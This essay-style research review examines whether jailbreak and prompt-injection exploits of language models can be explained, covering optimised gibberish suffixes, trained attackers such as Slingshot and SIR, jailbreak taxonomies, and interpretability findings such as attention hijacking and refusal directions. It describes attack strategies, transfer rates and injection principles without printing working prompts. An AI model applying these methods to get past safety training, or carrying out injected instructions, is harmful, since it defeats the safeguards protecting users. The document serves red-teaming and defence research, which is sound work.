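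### Familiar strategies in random strings

Nurlanov and colleagues took a more direct approach to gibberish and looked for strategies in the strings themselves. RAILS starts from random text and uses no examples of human jailbreaks, so any familiar strategy in its output would be a rediscovery. They identified six:

- giving the model a role to play
- replacing or postponing its instructions
- imitating program code
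- using technical jargon
- adding unusual formatting and separators
- using misspellings or rare grammar

People already knew about all six categories. A chart in the paper shows that formatting and the manipulation of instructions or context were the most common, but the text gives no figures. It also doesn't report who sorted the strings, whether a second person checked the sorting, or how many strings fitted none of the categories.

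Ji and colleagues give fuller figures for the GCG suffixes. They sorted 100 of Vicuna's paraphrases by hand and found that 25 specified a format for the reply, 23 involved a programming language, 17 changed the reply's tone, 10 used role play and 8 asked for another language. The remaining 17 fitted no category because the paraphrase had lost the suffix. They suggest that programming came up so often because many of the harmful requests were about code. But they took their categories from earlier work on readable jailbreaks, so any strategies they found were bound to be familiar.

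Neither study establishes that the strategies made the attacks work. Llama 2's vocabulary contains a lot of code, punctuation and foreign text, so a random string would often seem to use jargon, odd formatting or bad grammar. Someone could therefore sort random strings into at least three of the six RAILS categories even if none of them worked as a jailbreak.

RAILS keeps every string it tries, including the failures, so a better test would be easy. Researchers could mix successful and failed strings from the same search and give them to people who don't know which are which. If role play, for example, appeared much more often in the successful strings, it would be a plausible cause. Editing it out of those strings, as Liu and colleagues did with single words, would then test whether they succeed because of it.

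### Why shorter strings transfer better

The length of a suffix affects whether it works on other models. When Nurlanov and colleagues searched for suffixes on Llama 2, those of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on that model. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens did better on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, which were not used in the search. The researchers suggest that a short suffix has to exploit a weakness that many models share, while a longer one can exploit peculiarities of the model it was found on.

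This resembles the Go case, where the human version of the ring attack left out what was specific to KataGo and seemed to transfer better than the machine's. Short suffixes that transfer are probably the best ones to study for writing a recipe, because they have fewer tokens to explain and their success on several models rules out explanations that depend on one model's quirks.

Searching on several models at once also helped. Suffixes found using Llama 2 alone worked on 68.3% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 31.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding Vicuna and Qwen 7B to the search raised these rates to 82.9% and 51.2%. The rate for GPT-4 Turbo was much lower, at 12.2%. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised it to 22.0% but lowered the rates for the other two models. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests, which would mean that successes on GPT-4 Turbo rose from five to nine.

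The attacked models were already old when the paper came out in January 2026. The commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five open models were small and of similar age. Nurlanov and colleagues say that explaining why some token changes transfer better than others remains an open problem, so their six strategies don't yet explain the difference.

### Attackers that write prose from the start

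*Talking Nonsense*, a 2024 paper on gibberish prompts, noted that most recent work was already aiming for natural-looking suffixes instead. People can also understand much of the text from attackers trained by reinforcement learning, including GPT-Red, as written.

One of these attackers, Jailbreak-R1, writes out reasoning before each attack. *Red-TTT* (2026) trains Jailbreak-R1 further and passes only the attack to the victim. The reasoning describes what the attacker was trying to do, but the victim may have failed for another reason.

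Other methods produce something closer to a record of the strategy. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a program to choose from a fixed list of rewriting moves, such as combining two prompts or adding psychological pressure, and a second model rewrites the prompt accordingly. Researchers can therefore see which moves led to a success and could remove them one at a time. But the program can't discover moves that aren't on the list, and much of the detail still comes from the second model.

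Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce readable attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained a model called AutoInject to write prompt injections one token at a time, rewarding it when an AI agent carried out the attacker's task and also finished the user's. Its published examples are gibberish. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing AutoInject's results on its own models, where plain-language injections written by people succeeded 82–88% of the time. It therefore showed its attacker four examples at a time from a pool of 16 hand-written patterns. The attacker's suffixes are readable because people supplied readable examples, so we can't treat the familiar strategies in them as independent discoveries.

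Results on newer models are mixed. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried a simple reinforcement-learning attacker on GPT-5.4 as it used a web browser. The attacker failed in all 50 attempts, so there was no successful attack to explain. Hand-written attacks had also failed in all 20 attempts on each model tested. The paper warns against concluding that reinforcement-learning attackers can't succeed, because stronger ones train on far more queries.

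*David vs. Goliath* (2026) provides the clearest measure of what training adds. It trained an attacker called Slingshot to make other AI agents misbehave. On very difficult tasks that Slingshot had not seen before, 67.0% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 1.7% for the same model before training. The average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

The untrained model's instructions already described attack strategies, but those descriptions were evidently not enough. Training may have taught Slingshot strategies that the instructions left out, or better judgement about when and how to use the ones they contained. Researchers could find out by describing what the trained attacker does and giving that description to the untrained model. If the untrained model's success rate stayed near 1.7%, the description would be missing whatever made the trained attacker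 more successful, even if Slingshot's prompts are easy to read.

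## Do jailbreak taxonomies describe real weaknesses?

Some jailbreak categories probably describe real weaknesses, but the published numbers hardly test this. A jailbreak taxonomy sorts attacks into a few strategies, such as role play or encoding the request. It helps to explain exploits only if the attacks in a category work for the same reason. A person could then use the category to predict which new prompts will work, and a developer could stop many attacks with one fix. But attacks that look alike can succeed for different reasons.

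A label could identify a weakness in the model only if it describes the attack, but some labels describe the harm the attacker wants, which has nothing to do with why the attack works. For example, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six language models vote on which of 14 kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing, each harmful request belonged to. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, keep the harm separate from the attack, because one way of disguising a request can serve many harmful aims.

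Four checks would help to tell a weakness from a convenient label:

- Do new attacks fit the categories?
- Do people who sort the same attacks independently agree?
- Can someone make a working attack from the label alone?
- Does a defence trained on some attacks in a category stop the others?

### Two causes of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two main causes of jailbreaks, one of which is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break an instruction or be an implausible continuation. Searches for prompts that make the model start with a compliant opening, such as "Sure", probably exploit this conflict, because a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening.

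The other cause is mismatched generalisation, where a model learns to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers. So it may understand a request in an unusual encoding or a rare language but fail to refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

Mismatched generalisation is a testable explanation. If it is right, an encoded request should fail against a model that can't decode it, work against a model that can, and stop working once safety training covers that encoding. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that researchers have repeatedly found this pattern.

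Competing objectives are harder to test, because almost any successful jailbreak can be described as a conflict between helpfulness and safety, so the label alone rules out very little. Researchers could train copies of a model to follow instructions more or less strictly, then see whether this changes the success rate of role-play attacks but not of encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design attacks, and the most effective ones combined several techniques, which makes it hard to assign each attack a single cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both causes and adds two more classes, "lack of robustness" and "mixed attacks". The extra classes cover more attacks but explain less, because "mixed" means only that an attack fits more than one class, and "lack of robustness" nearly restates that the attack works.

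### How researchers build taxonomies

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a taxonomy with four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. To build it, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues searched research databases and GitHub collections for attacks that became public between 2015 and 2025. They drafted a tree from existing taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge, then revised it where the collected attacks didn't fit. They stopped when every attack had exactly one place and no branch needed splitting or merging.

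The taxonomy places each prompt in one category according to its dominant mechanism, and leaves out prompts that combine techniques so closely that none dominates. It also covers only attacks that fit in a single message, so it excludes gradual persuasion over a conversation and instructions hidden in a web page or document.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, give each attack two labels. One describes how the attacker finds the prompt:

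- writing a single prompt
- sampling many prompts and keeping the best
- adapting prompts by internal rules, without querying the victim
- adapting prompts to the victim's replies

The other label describes the disguise, called the carrier. The request may be reworded, placed in a story or role, put into a formal structure such as code, or scrambled so that the model has to reconstruct it. A fifth class covers combinations of these.

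This separation is useful because only the finished prompt reaches the victim model, which would respond the same way whether a person or a search program produced it. The search label therefore describes the attacker's work, and only the carrier could describe a weakness. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attack methods into six classes, mostly by how they produce the prompt. The paper suggests that these classes could cover most current attacks, but even complete coverage would reveal little about what the attacks exploit.

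*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes an automated attack that chooses among 164 strategies in 11 families. The researchers started from jailbreak prompts that had already worked, taken from public collections and earlier studies. GPT and Claude models proposed labels for the strategies and arranged them into a tree, and the researchers supervised and reviewed the results.

Some of TRAP's families have unclear boundaries. The largest, with 35 strategies, is called "modern AI techniques", which doesn't describe a weakness. It includes a strategy that gives the model an unrestricted persona, although role play has its own family. Encoding a request is listed under "jailbreak techniques", although another family covers obfuscation. A person sorting new attacks could reasonably put either strategy in a different family.

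Other taxonomies draw more directly on people's attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) combines earlier classifications with attacks collected in a red-teaming challenge, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its taxonomy groups 50 strategies into seven families. 0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* follows a study of people who attack language models.

| Taxonomy | Where the attacks came from | Who sorted them |
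|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Research papers, practitioners' reports and public collections, with both hand-written and automated attacks | Researchers |
| Jailbreak Foundry | Published methods, many of them automated | Researchers |
| TRAP | Successful prompts and documented methods | Language models, with researchers reviewing |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Earlier taxonomies and a red-teaming challenge | Researchers |
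| *JailbreakRadar* | 17 published methods, some written by people and some automated | Researchers |

None of the taxonomies in the table started only from strings that a search had found without human examples. The MLCommons rules also exclude any source that lacks the detail needed to classify its attack, so many such strings would be hard to include, and an exploit that nobody can describe may never enter the collection.

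### Do new attacks fit?

To test coverage fairly, researchers would need to stop revising the taxonomy and then collect new attacks to classify. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues can place every attack in their collection, but they left out mixed cases and kept revising their taxonomy until the rest fit. This suggests they built it carefully, but it doesn't show how many future attacks will fit.

The report on the benchmark doesn't provide this test either. Maple, Yucel and colleagues used 12 existing attacks, chosen to include at least one from each of the eight categories. Because the attacks were chosen to fit the categories, they can't show whether other attacks fall outside them. MLCommons doesn't publish the attack set, so outsiders can't sort the attacks themselves.

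The closest evidence comes from two studies that sorted optimised suffixes. Ji and colleagues couldn't place 17 of their 100. Nurlanov and colleagues sorted theirs into six strategies but didn't report how many they couldn't place.

A taxonomy can also cover many attacks just because its categories are vague. TRAP's "modern AI techniques" and the "mixed" classes in other taxonomies could include many new attacks, but they would be almost no help in predicting which ones work.

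### Do people agree on the labels?

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues want independent annotators to give the same prompt the same label. An average for "role play" means little if one team uses that label for prompts that another team labels "story".

The agreement figures published with these systems measure how consistently people judged the models' answers, not how consistently they sorted attacks into mechanisms. For the benchmark, nine people judged 40 model responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, 0.63 on whether it gave practical help, and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable.

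The TRAP paper also reports agreement on answers. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measured agreement among the automated judges and the human majority vote on whether each attack had succeeded. It was 0.41, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so disagreement was 59% of what chance would produce. People might agree more about a prompt's category, since a role or an encoding is often easy to recognise, but these figures don't measure that.

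This disagreement affects the taxonomies indirectly, because researchers rank categories by how often their attacks succeed, and the ranking can change with the judge. On the same set of responses, one automated judge counted 23% as jailbroken and another counted 79%, while the human majority vote gave 46%.

It would be easy to test whether people agree on the labels by having several of them read the category definitions and sort the same prompts independently. The prompts should include mixed attacks and optimised suffixes, because almost any taxonomy would look reliable on textbook examples. Even high agreement would show only that people recognise the same pattern, which might have nothing to do with why the model complied.

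### Is the label enough to make an attack?

Fang and colleagues come closest to testing this, although their system works from complete papers. One language model reads a paper and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks, 22 with the original code available and eight from the papers' text alone.

On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates on test requests were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates, but the typical gap was 5.7 points in either direction. Individual gaps ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The average may be slightly too favourable, because the system made an extra attempt to repair attacks that fell more than 10 points short of their published rates, but not attacks that exceeded theirs.

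The results show that a language model can reproduce an attack from a full description, but they don't show that it can do so from a label alone. The planning model copies prompt templates word for word because small changes can alter how well the attack works. A label such as "contextual wrapper" doesn't include the template.

The MLCommons benchmark also needed more than labels. For each attack, the team tried several documented settings on about 15 development prompts and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Even so, they sometimes couldn't reproduce the published success rates. They suggest that differences in models, evaluation settings and definitions of success contributed. An earlier summary of the project (MLCommons, 2026) recommends that categories be executable, meaning that people can turn them into test prompts. Much of an attack's success seems to depend on the code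 and settings used to implement its category.

TRAP gives a rough measure of how much examples add to a named strategy. In one experiment, researchers ran it with and without a memory of successful prompts, allowing ten attempts on each of 52 harmful requests. Both versions had the same 164 strategies and their templates. On GPT-4o mini, TRAP succeeded on 61.5% of requests with the memory and 23.1% without it. The memory did not improve results on DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a strategy and its templates are enough therefore depends on the target model.

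All of these attackers are programs. A human version of the test would give some people a category's name and definition, without example prompts, and compare their results with those of people given only the harmful request. It would need secure conditions and requests that are safe to test, but only this version would satisfy the execution test.

### Do attacks in a family behave alike?

If the strategies in a family exploit the same weakness, finding one that works should help an attacker find others. TRAP relies on this idea. After each attempt, it adjusts its preference for the chosen strategy and, to a lesser degree, for that strategy's family.

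Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared this tree with a flat list of the same 36 strategies, so that only the grouping differed. One of the seven victim models, GPT-OSS-120B, resisted every attack. Across the other six, the tree version succeeded on 247 of 312 requests and the flat version on 241. Four of the six extra successes came from a single model. On Mistral 7B and DeepSeek V3.2, both versions succeeded on more than 90% of requests, so the families could not have helped much there. Still, the grouping that the language models proposed seems to have helped the attacker little.

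Adding more strategies also helped only slightly. With the same fixed memory of examples, the full tree of 164 strategies succeeded on 261 of the 312 requests, compared with 247 for the tree of 36. Eleven of the 14 extra successes were on GPT-4o mini. This fits the claim that a few strategies account for most successful attacks, at least on these models and with these judges.

But the strategies that work best differ from model to model. Among the eight families that TRAP used most, steganography and obfuscation ranked first on DeepSeek V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Disguising a request as specialist work in some field ranked first on Mistral 7B and Qwen3 235B, but sixth on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. TRAP chose its strategies adaptively, so some families got more trials than others. Even so, we can't tell from a family's name how vulnerable a particular model is to it.

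The MLCommons benchmark averages its results over eight models with openly available weights. It submitted 264 harmful requests both directly and in disguise. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for direct requests to 18.7% under attack. By category, the averages were:

| Kind of attack | Share of responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| No attack | 11.1% |
| Role play and templates | 35.7% |
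| Wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of small textual change | 12.0–14.9% |

Attacks that give the model a role or a format did much better than those that change the surface of the request or simply order the model to ignore its rules. This is consistent with the idea of competing objectives, since a role or a format gives the model another instruction to follow. Encoding attacks may have scored low because safety training now covers common encodings, or because some models failed to decode the request. Results from the three smaller models in the benchmark could show which explanation is right, but Maple, Yucel and colleagues withhold each model's results by category.

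Each average is also based on very few attacks. The team excluded one of the 12 because of a problem with the automated judge, leaving 11 attacks across seven categories. The high figure for role play could therefore reflect one or two well-chosen attacks, and a different role-play attack might do no better than an encoded request.

The judge adds more uncertainty. When the team checked it against human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. These rates can't both hold on the benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, and it flagged only 18.7%. The responses used for the check were probably harder to judge. Readers therefore can't use the error rates to correct the averages, and the errors may be larger for some categories than for others.

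### Does fixing part of a category fix the rest?

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested a defense built from one example of each jailbreak strategy, using an earlier generation of models. A language model wrote many prompts similar to each example, and the researchers trained a classifier to block them. Successful attacks became more than 240 times rarer among new prompts made with the same methods, and more than 15 times rarer among unfamiliar variants.

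So one example can help a defence block many related attacks. But the classifier learned from all the strategies together, and may have learned to recognise harmful requests in general. If so, its success is weak evidence that the individual strategies are real categories.

In the MLCommons results, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to direct ones. These newer models may have learned what jailbreaks look like and refused the disguised requests for that reason. Alternatively, they may not have understood the requests, or the judge may not have understood their answers. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

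If the models were reacting to the disguise, the category would be useful to a defender even if it didn't identify the underlying weakness. But a model that refuses everything framed as role play would also refuse harmless stories.

Blocking a familiar attack can leave others working, as KataGo's developers found when they trained it on some kinds of ring. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for prompt injections against agents that operate a computer. A fixed, hand-written injection succeeded in 16% of 50 cases on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on the newer Opus 4.8 and none on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated attacker, allowed up to ten attempts per case, still succeeded in 24% of cases on Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini. The fixed injection had only one attempt, and nobody outside the companies knows which attacks the models trained on, so this isn't a clean test of a category.

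To test whether a category describes a real weakness, researchers could train a defence on half the attacks in that category, then try it on the other half, on attacks from other categories, and on harmless requests in the same form. If the weakness is real, the defence should protect much better against the unseen attacks from its own category than against attacks from the others. The harmless requests would show whether the defence had only learned to refuse a style of writing.

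### Strategies distilled from failed attacks

SIR, the automated attacker in those tests, adds to its own library of strategies. The library starts with 11 plain-language principles that the researchers wrote, based partly on strategies seen in large red-teaming competitions. Seven concern the content of an injection and four concern its presentation. An attacking language model combines a few principles into an injection for the task at hand. If the attempt fails, a language model examines what the agent did, proposes a reason for the failure and writes a new principle, which SIR adds to the library for later tasks.

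An attempt succeeds only if the agent both carries out the attacker's action and finishes the user's task. Programs check the state of the computer afterwards, so the results avoid the disagreements between judges that affect jailbreak studies. The table gives the number of successful cases out of 50, with up to ten attempts per case in both columns.

| Victim | Starting principles only | With principles learned from failures |
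|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 14 |

SIR did better with the learned principles and the starting list together than with the starting list alone. Nobody compared the new principles alone with the old ones alone, so it's unclear which are better. Some of the gain may also come from SIR adapting to a task it had already failed, which would help even if its new principle were useless on other tasks.

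Xiong and colleagues addressed that problem by freezing the library and testing it on 50 cases involving a type of task that SIR hadn't seen. The attacker got no feedback. Adding the library raised successes from 14 to 24 on Opus 4.6, from 6 to 10 on Opus 4.8 and from 3 to 13 on Gemini. This is the best evidence that the principles are at least partly general. A further control would replace the library with other advice of the same length, since any extra suggestions might make the attacker's attempts more varied.

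Transfer between models was weaker. The researchers added two principles learned from attacks on Opus 4.6 to the starting list, one at a time. Each addition gained two to five cases out of 50 on each of the other two models. All four results went in the same direction, but with so few cases, chance could explain any one of them.

SIR also partly answers a question that Slingshot left open: whether a description can capture what an attacker has learned. Slingshot improved through training, so its skill was in its weights. SIR's models don't change, so whatever it learns has to be written down as text. At least for prompt injection, then, some of what an attacker learns can be put into words and used in another run.

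In the experiments, the reader is always a language model, Grok 4.3. No person learned the principles and wrote an injection from them, so the execution test has not been done. A language model may get more from a principle than a person would, or need less detail, because it has read many examples of similar writing. But a person might use a principle more cleverly. Since the principles are already in plain language, a simple experiment would be to give them to one group of people and only the starting list to another.

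The explanations in the library may be wrong even where the principles help. The analysing model uses the agent's actions, and any reasoning the agent reports, to guess which defence stopped an attempt. Xiong and colleagues call the results candidate principles and judge them by whether later attempts succeed. To apply the cause test, they would have to remove one principle's contribution from a successful injection, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the attack fails.

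### Grouping attacks by their effect on the model

People sort jailbreaks by features they can read. A different approach would ignore the wording and group attacks by their effects on the victim model. Two attacks would belong together if both worked on the same models and the same fix stopped both. TRAP's rankings are a start because they show which families succeed on which models, but this approach would also need results for individual strategies and for models before and after a fix.

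Researchers could also record a network's internal activity as it processes each prompt, and group the prompts that change this activity in similar ways. These groups might not match the human labels. For example, if role play and encoding both weakened the signal that a model uses to detect harmful requests, the usual labels would divide one weakness into two categories. Two role-play prompts might also affect different signals, in which case a fix for one weakness might do nothing about the other, even though both prompts have the same label.

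Grouping jailbreaks by the model's internal activity could bring researchers closer to the cause, but the groups might have no recognisable theme, so nobody could tell from reading a new prompt which group it belonged to. The groups could also be misleading, since prompts may produce similar activity because they share a topic or a length. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the activity directly and check whether the jailbreak stops working.

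## Can looking inside a model explain why an exploit works?

Looking inside a model can partly explain why an exploit works. Researchers have found which internal connections many optimised suffixes depend on, and have stopped a large share of those jailbreaks by changing the model's activity. But people have rarely learned how to write a new attack from these findings. Researchers have had more success with image classifiers, where looking inside a network has led them to tricks that anyone could carry out.

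A recipe is what a person does to carry out an exploit, such as building a ring around a small group of stones. Those moves trigger a mechanism inside the model, such as a miscount of the ring's liberties. Someone could know exactly which numbers inside a model go wrong without knowing what input would cause the error.

### What researchers look at

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the input or the previous layer's numbers. In KataGo, a layer has many channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In a language model, every token has a long list of numbers that each layer updates.

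Language models also use attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds information from those tokens according to their weights. Attention is the only way one token can affect the activations at another.

Networks often seem to represent a concept as a direction, which is a pattern of higher and lower activations across many units. The vectors that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero were such directions. Researchers can measure how strongly a pattern appears, or add it to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

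Measuring a model's internal activity can show that some activity appears whenever an exploit works, but this is only a correlation. The activity may cause the model's failure, result from it or be a side effect. An intervention changes the activity while keeping the input the same. If the exploit then stops working, the activity probably matters, although the exploit may need other things too.

### Where KataGo's view of a ring changes

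Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's activations on pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completed or broke a ring. They found the clearest difference at layer 26, a little over halfway through the network. There, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. The same two channels stood out in a position built by hand, one from a person's game against KataGo, and one adapted from the adversary's play. The change was weaker in the last position, where the ring was safe.

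As a control, the researchers took a position whose ring was already broken and made an equally small change unrelated to the ring. The two channels showed nothing unusual.

They also compared versions of KataGo from before and after its developers added ring positions to its training. On one of the ring positions, the same channels differed between the old network and the latest retrained one. The retrained networks differed from the old one much more than other networks did after a similar amount of ordinary training. The differences were small up to about layer 11 and large at around layers 16 to 22.

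This narrows down where in the network to look for the error, but it doesn't show what the network computes there, so it can't settle whether Wu is right about the miscounted liberties. The researchers note that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the networks start to differ in earlier layers.

The evidence about the channels is also only correlational. Editing the board shows that a ring affects them, but Wang and colleagues didn't edit the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement recovered. The two channels might simply carry KataGo's estimate of who is winning, which concerns the whole board and changes sharply when a ring is broken or when the network has trained on rings. The control doesn't rule this out, because moving an irrelevant stone should hardly affect the estimate. A better control would use positions without rings in which a small edit changes the estimate as much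 as breaking a ring does.

Wang and colleagues suggest layer 26 as a possible place for a targeted fix but didn't try one. The developers didn't need to know about the channels to train KataGo on ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues still beat that defence with new adversaries.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

Studies of jailbreaks have gone further by intervening inside the model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each search used a single harmful request, but most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of a set of 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. Suffixes that work on many requests are called universal.

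Chat software adds a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer, to mark the start of the model's turn. The model reads these tokens last, so the information that reaches them from the earlier text strongly affects how the answer starts. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail.

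The suffix must do more than make the model begin with "Sure". When the researchers supplied a compliant opening themselves and repeated the test, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The results of Nurlanov and colleagues also suggest that the suffix does more than produce the opening.

The researchers then tried the reverse on 300 failed attacks. They paired each one with a successful attack on the same request, and copied what attention had added at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then worked. So the jailbreaks almost always need this connection, and it is often enough by itself to make an attack work.

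To measure how far a suffix dominates, the researchers used a score that can be written as

D = (s · y) / ‖y‖²

Here y is everything attention adds to the last fixed token in one layer, and s is the part from the suffix. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, and in some layers the suffix accounts for nearly all of that total and the harmful request for almost none. The suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other added texts the researchers tried, including hand-written jailbreaks. The researchers call this effect hijacking.

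It suggests that the jailbreak works because the tokens that shape the model's first words contain a lot of information about the suffix and little about the request, so the request is less likely to trigger a refusal.

The link between hijacking and universality is weaker. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation at the best layer was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. The correlation held among attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. When the researchers changed the search to favour hijacking, the suffixes it found worked on between 1.1 and about 5 times as many requests on average, depending on the model. This result is better evidence that hijacking helps to make a suffix universal than the correlation is.

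The same finding led to a defence. As the model reads a prompt, a program finds the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the fixed tokens and cuts them to a tenth of their size. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 prompts, 60% of which succeeded without the defence. With it, 9% succeeded on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two percentage points or less. However, the suffixes came from searches against undefended models, so a new search against a defended model might do better, as happened with KataGo.

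A person can't work out what to write from these findings. A program can measure hijacking before the model produces any words, which could help it predict which suffixes will be universal, but a person can't see hijacking by reading the suffix. Nobody has explained why those particular tokens attract so much attention. The experiments cover only suffixes from GCG, on small models from 2024.

### Does one direction control refusal?

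An earlier idea was that jailbreaks work by suppressing a single internal signal. Arditi and colleagues put the claim in the title of their 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, researchers in this area usually compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and take the difference as a direction. Jailbreaks move the activations away from the harmful side, and researchers can make a model refuse more or less by changing its activations along this direction.

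Later studies suggest that no single direction controls every refusal. If one did, very different jailbreaks might share a mechanism, and a single fix might stop them all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined 200 harmful prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They found several dozen features that regularly contributed to refusals. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a concept people can name. These features fell loosely into several groups, and the paper cites research that describes refusal as a cone, meaning a range of related directions.

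Hijacking could also explain the shift found in the earlier studies. If little information about the request reaches the last tokens, activity there will look less like the activity a harmful request normally produces.

### What labelled directions reveal about gibberish

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured 1,036 directions at once. Each stands for a pair of opposites, such as pursuing a goal honestly and gaming the reward. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of the pair, and the researchers subtracted one average from the other:

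v = (mean activation on stories about the concept) − (mean activation on stories about its opposite)

They checked that the directions picked out the right concepts in real conversations and web pages. Adding a direction to a model's activations also pushed its answers towards the concept that direction represented.

The researchers then searched for suffixes for 620 harmful requests on each of three open models. They compared each model's activations just before it answered, with and without the suffix. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the suffixes moved activations from refusing encoded requests towards fulfilling them, and from resisting hypothetical framings towards accepting them.

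These shifts are correlations, so they don't establish that the model treats the gibberish as a code or a hypothetical question, as the taxonomies would suggest. Some of the labels also look arbitrary. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the ten largest shifts included one from inclusive to exclusive design and another from guilt to innocence. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading on one direction can come from a related direction nearby. Many of the safety directions may share a general pattern for refusing or complying, in which case any successful jailbreak would shift them all. Adding random gibberish to the same requests would show how much of the shift comes from strange text in general.

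The researchers tested the directions by intervention. For each model, they chose the five directions that had shifted most at one layer and pushed the activity back towards the safe end, one direction at a time. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers to 520 requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Suffix alone | Push towards a safety concept | Push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
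| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

On Qwen, the push stopped most of the harm, although a random push reduced it by about a third as much. The effect on Llama was smaller, but disruption alone can explain hardly any of it. The suffixes rarely worked on Gemma, so there was little harm to prevent. In a separate test on 100 harmless requests, the push caused almost no refusals.

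These results show that shifting the model's activity along these directions can restore a refusal, but not that the suffix worked by shifting it the other way. A strong enough push towards refusing might stop a jailbreak whatever its cause. A more direct test would push the activity towards the unsafe end on harmful requests without a suffix. If the model then complied, the shift could be enough to explain the jailbreak. The published experiments apply the push only to prompts with suffixes and to harmless requests.

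The labels might still give a person ideas for an attack, but the most suggestive ones, such as encoding and hypothetical framing, name tricks people already knew. Scherbakov and colleagues didn't ask anyone to use the labels to write a new prompt.

### One jailbreak, step by step

Lindsey and colleagues traced a single readable jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku in much more detail. The prompt asks how to make a weapon but disguises its name, so the model has to piece the name together. The model begins to answer, then refuses.

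To follow what happened, the researchers used a second network that imitates the model with 30 million features. They drew an attribution graph, a map of how these features influence one another on the way to a particular output word. The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by turning features up or down in the real model. Their account goes like this:

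1. When a user asks the question directly, features for the weapon combine with features for making things. Together they activate features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal.
2. When the name is disguised, the model works out each part of it separately. The parts come together only in the output, so the model has no internal representation of the whole word until it has written it.
3. Even then, the model fails to connect the weapon with the request for instructions, and the features for harmful requests stay weak.
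4. The model starts its answer by restating the task. Its own words now activate the features for making the weapon, but it tends to finish a sentence it has begun.
5. At the start of the next sentence, the features for harmful requests help to produce a refusal.

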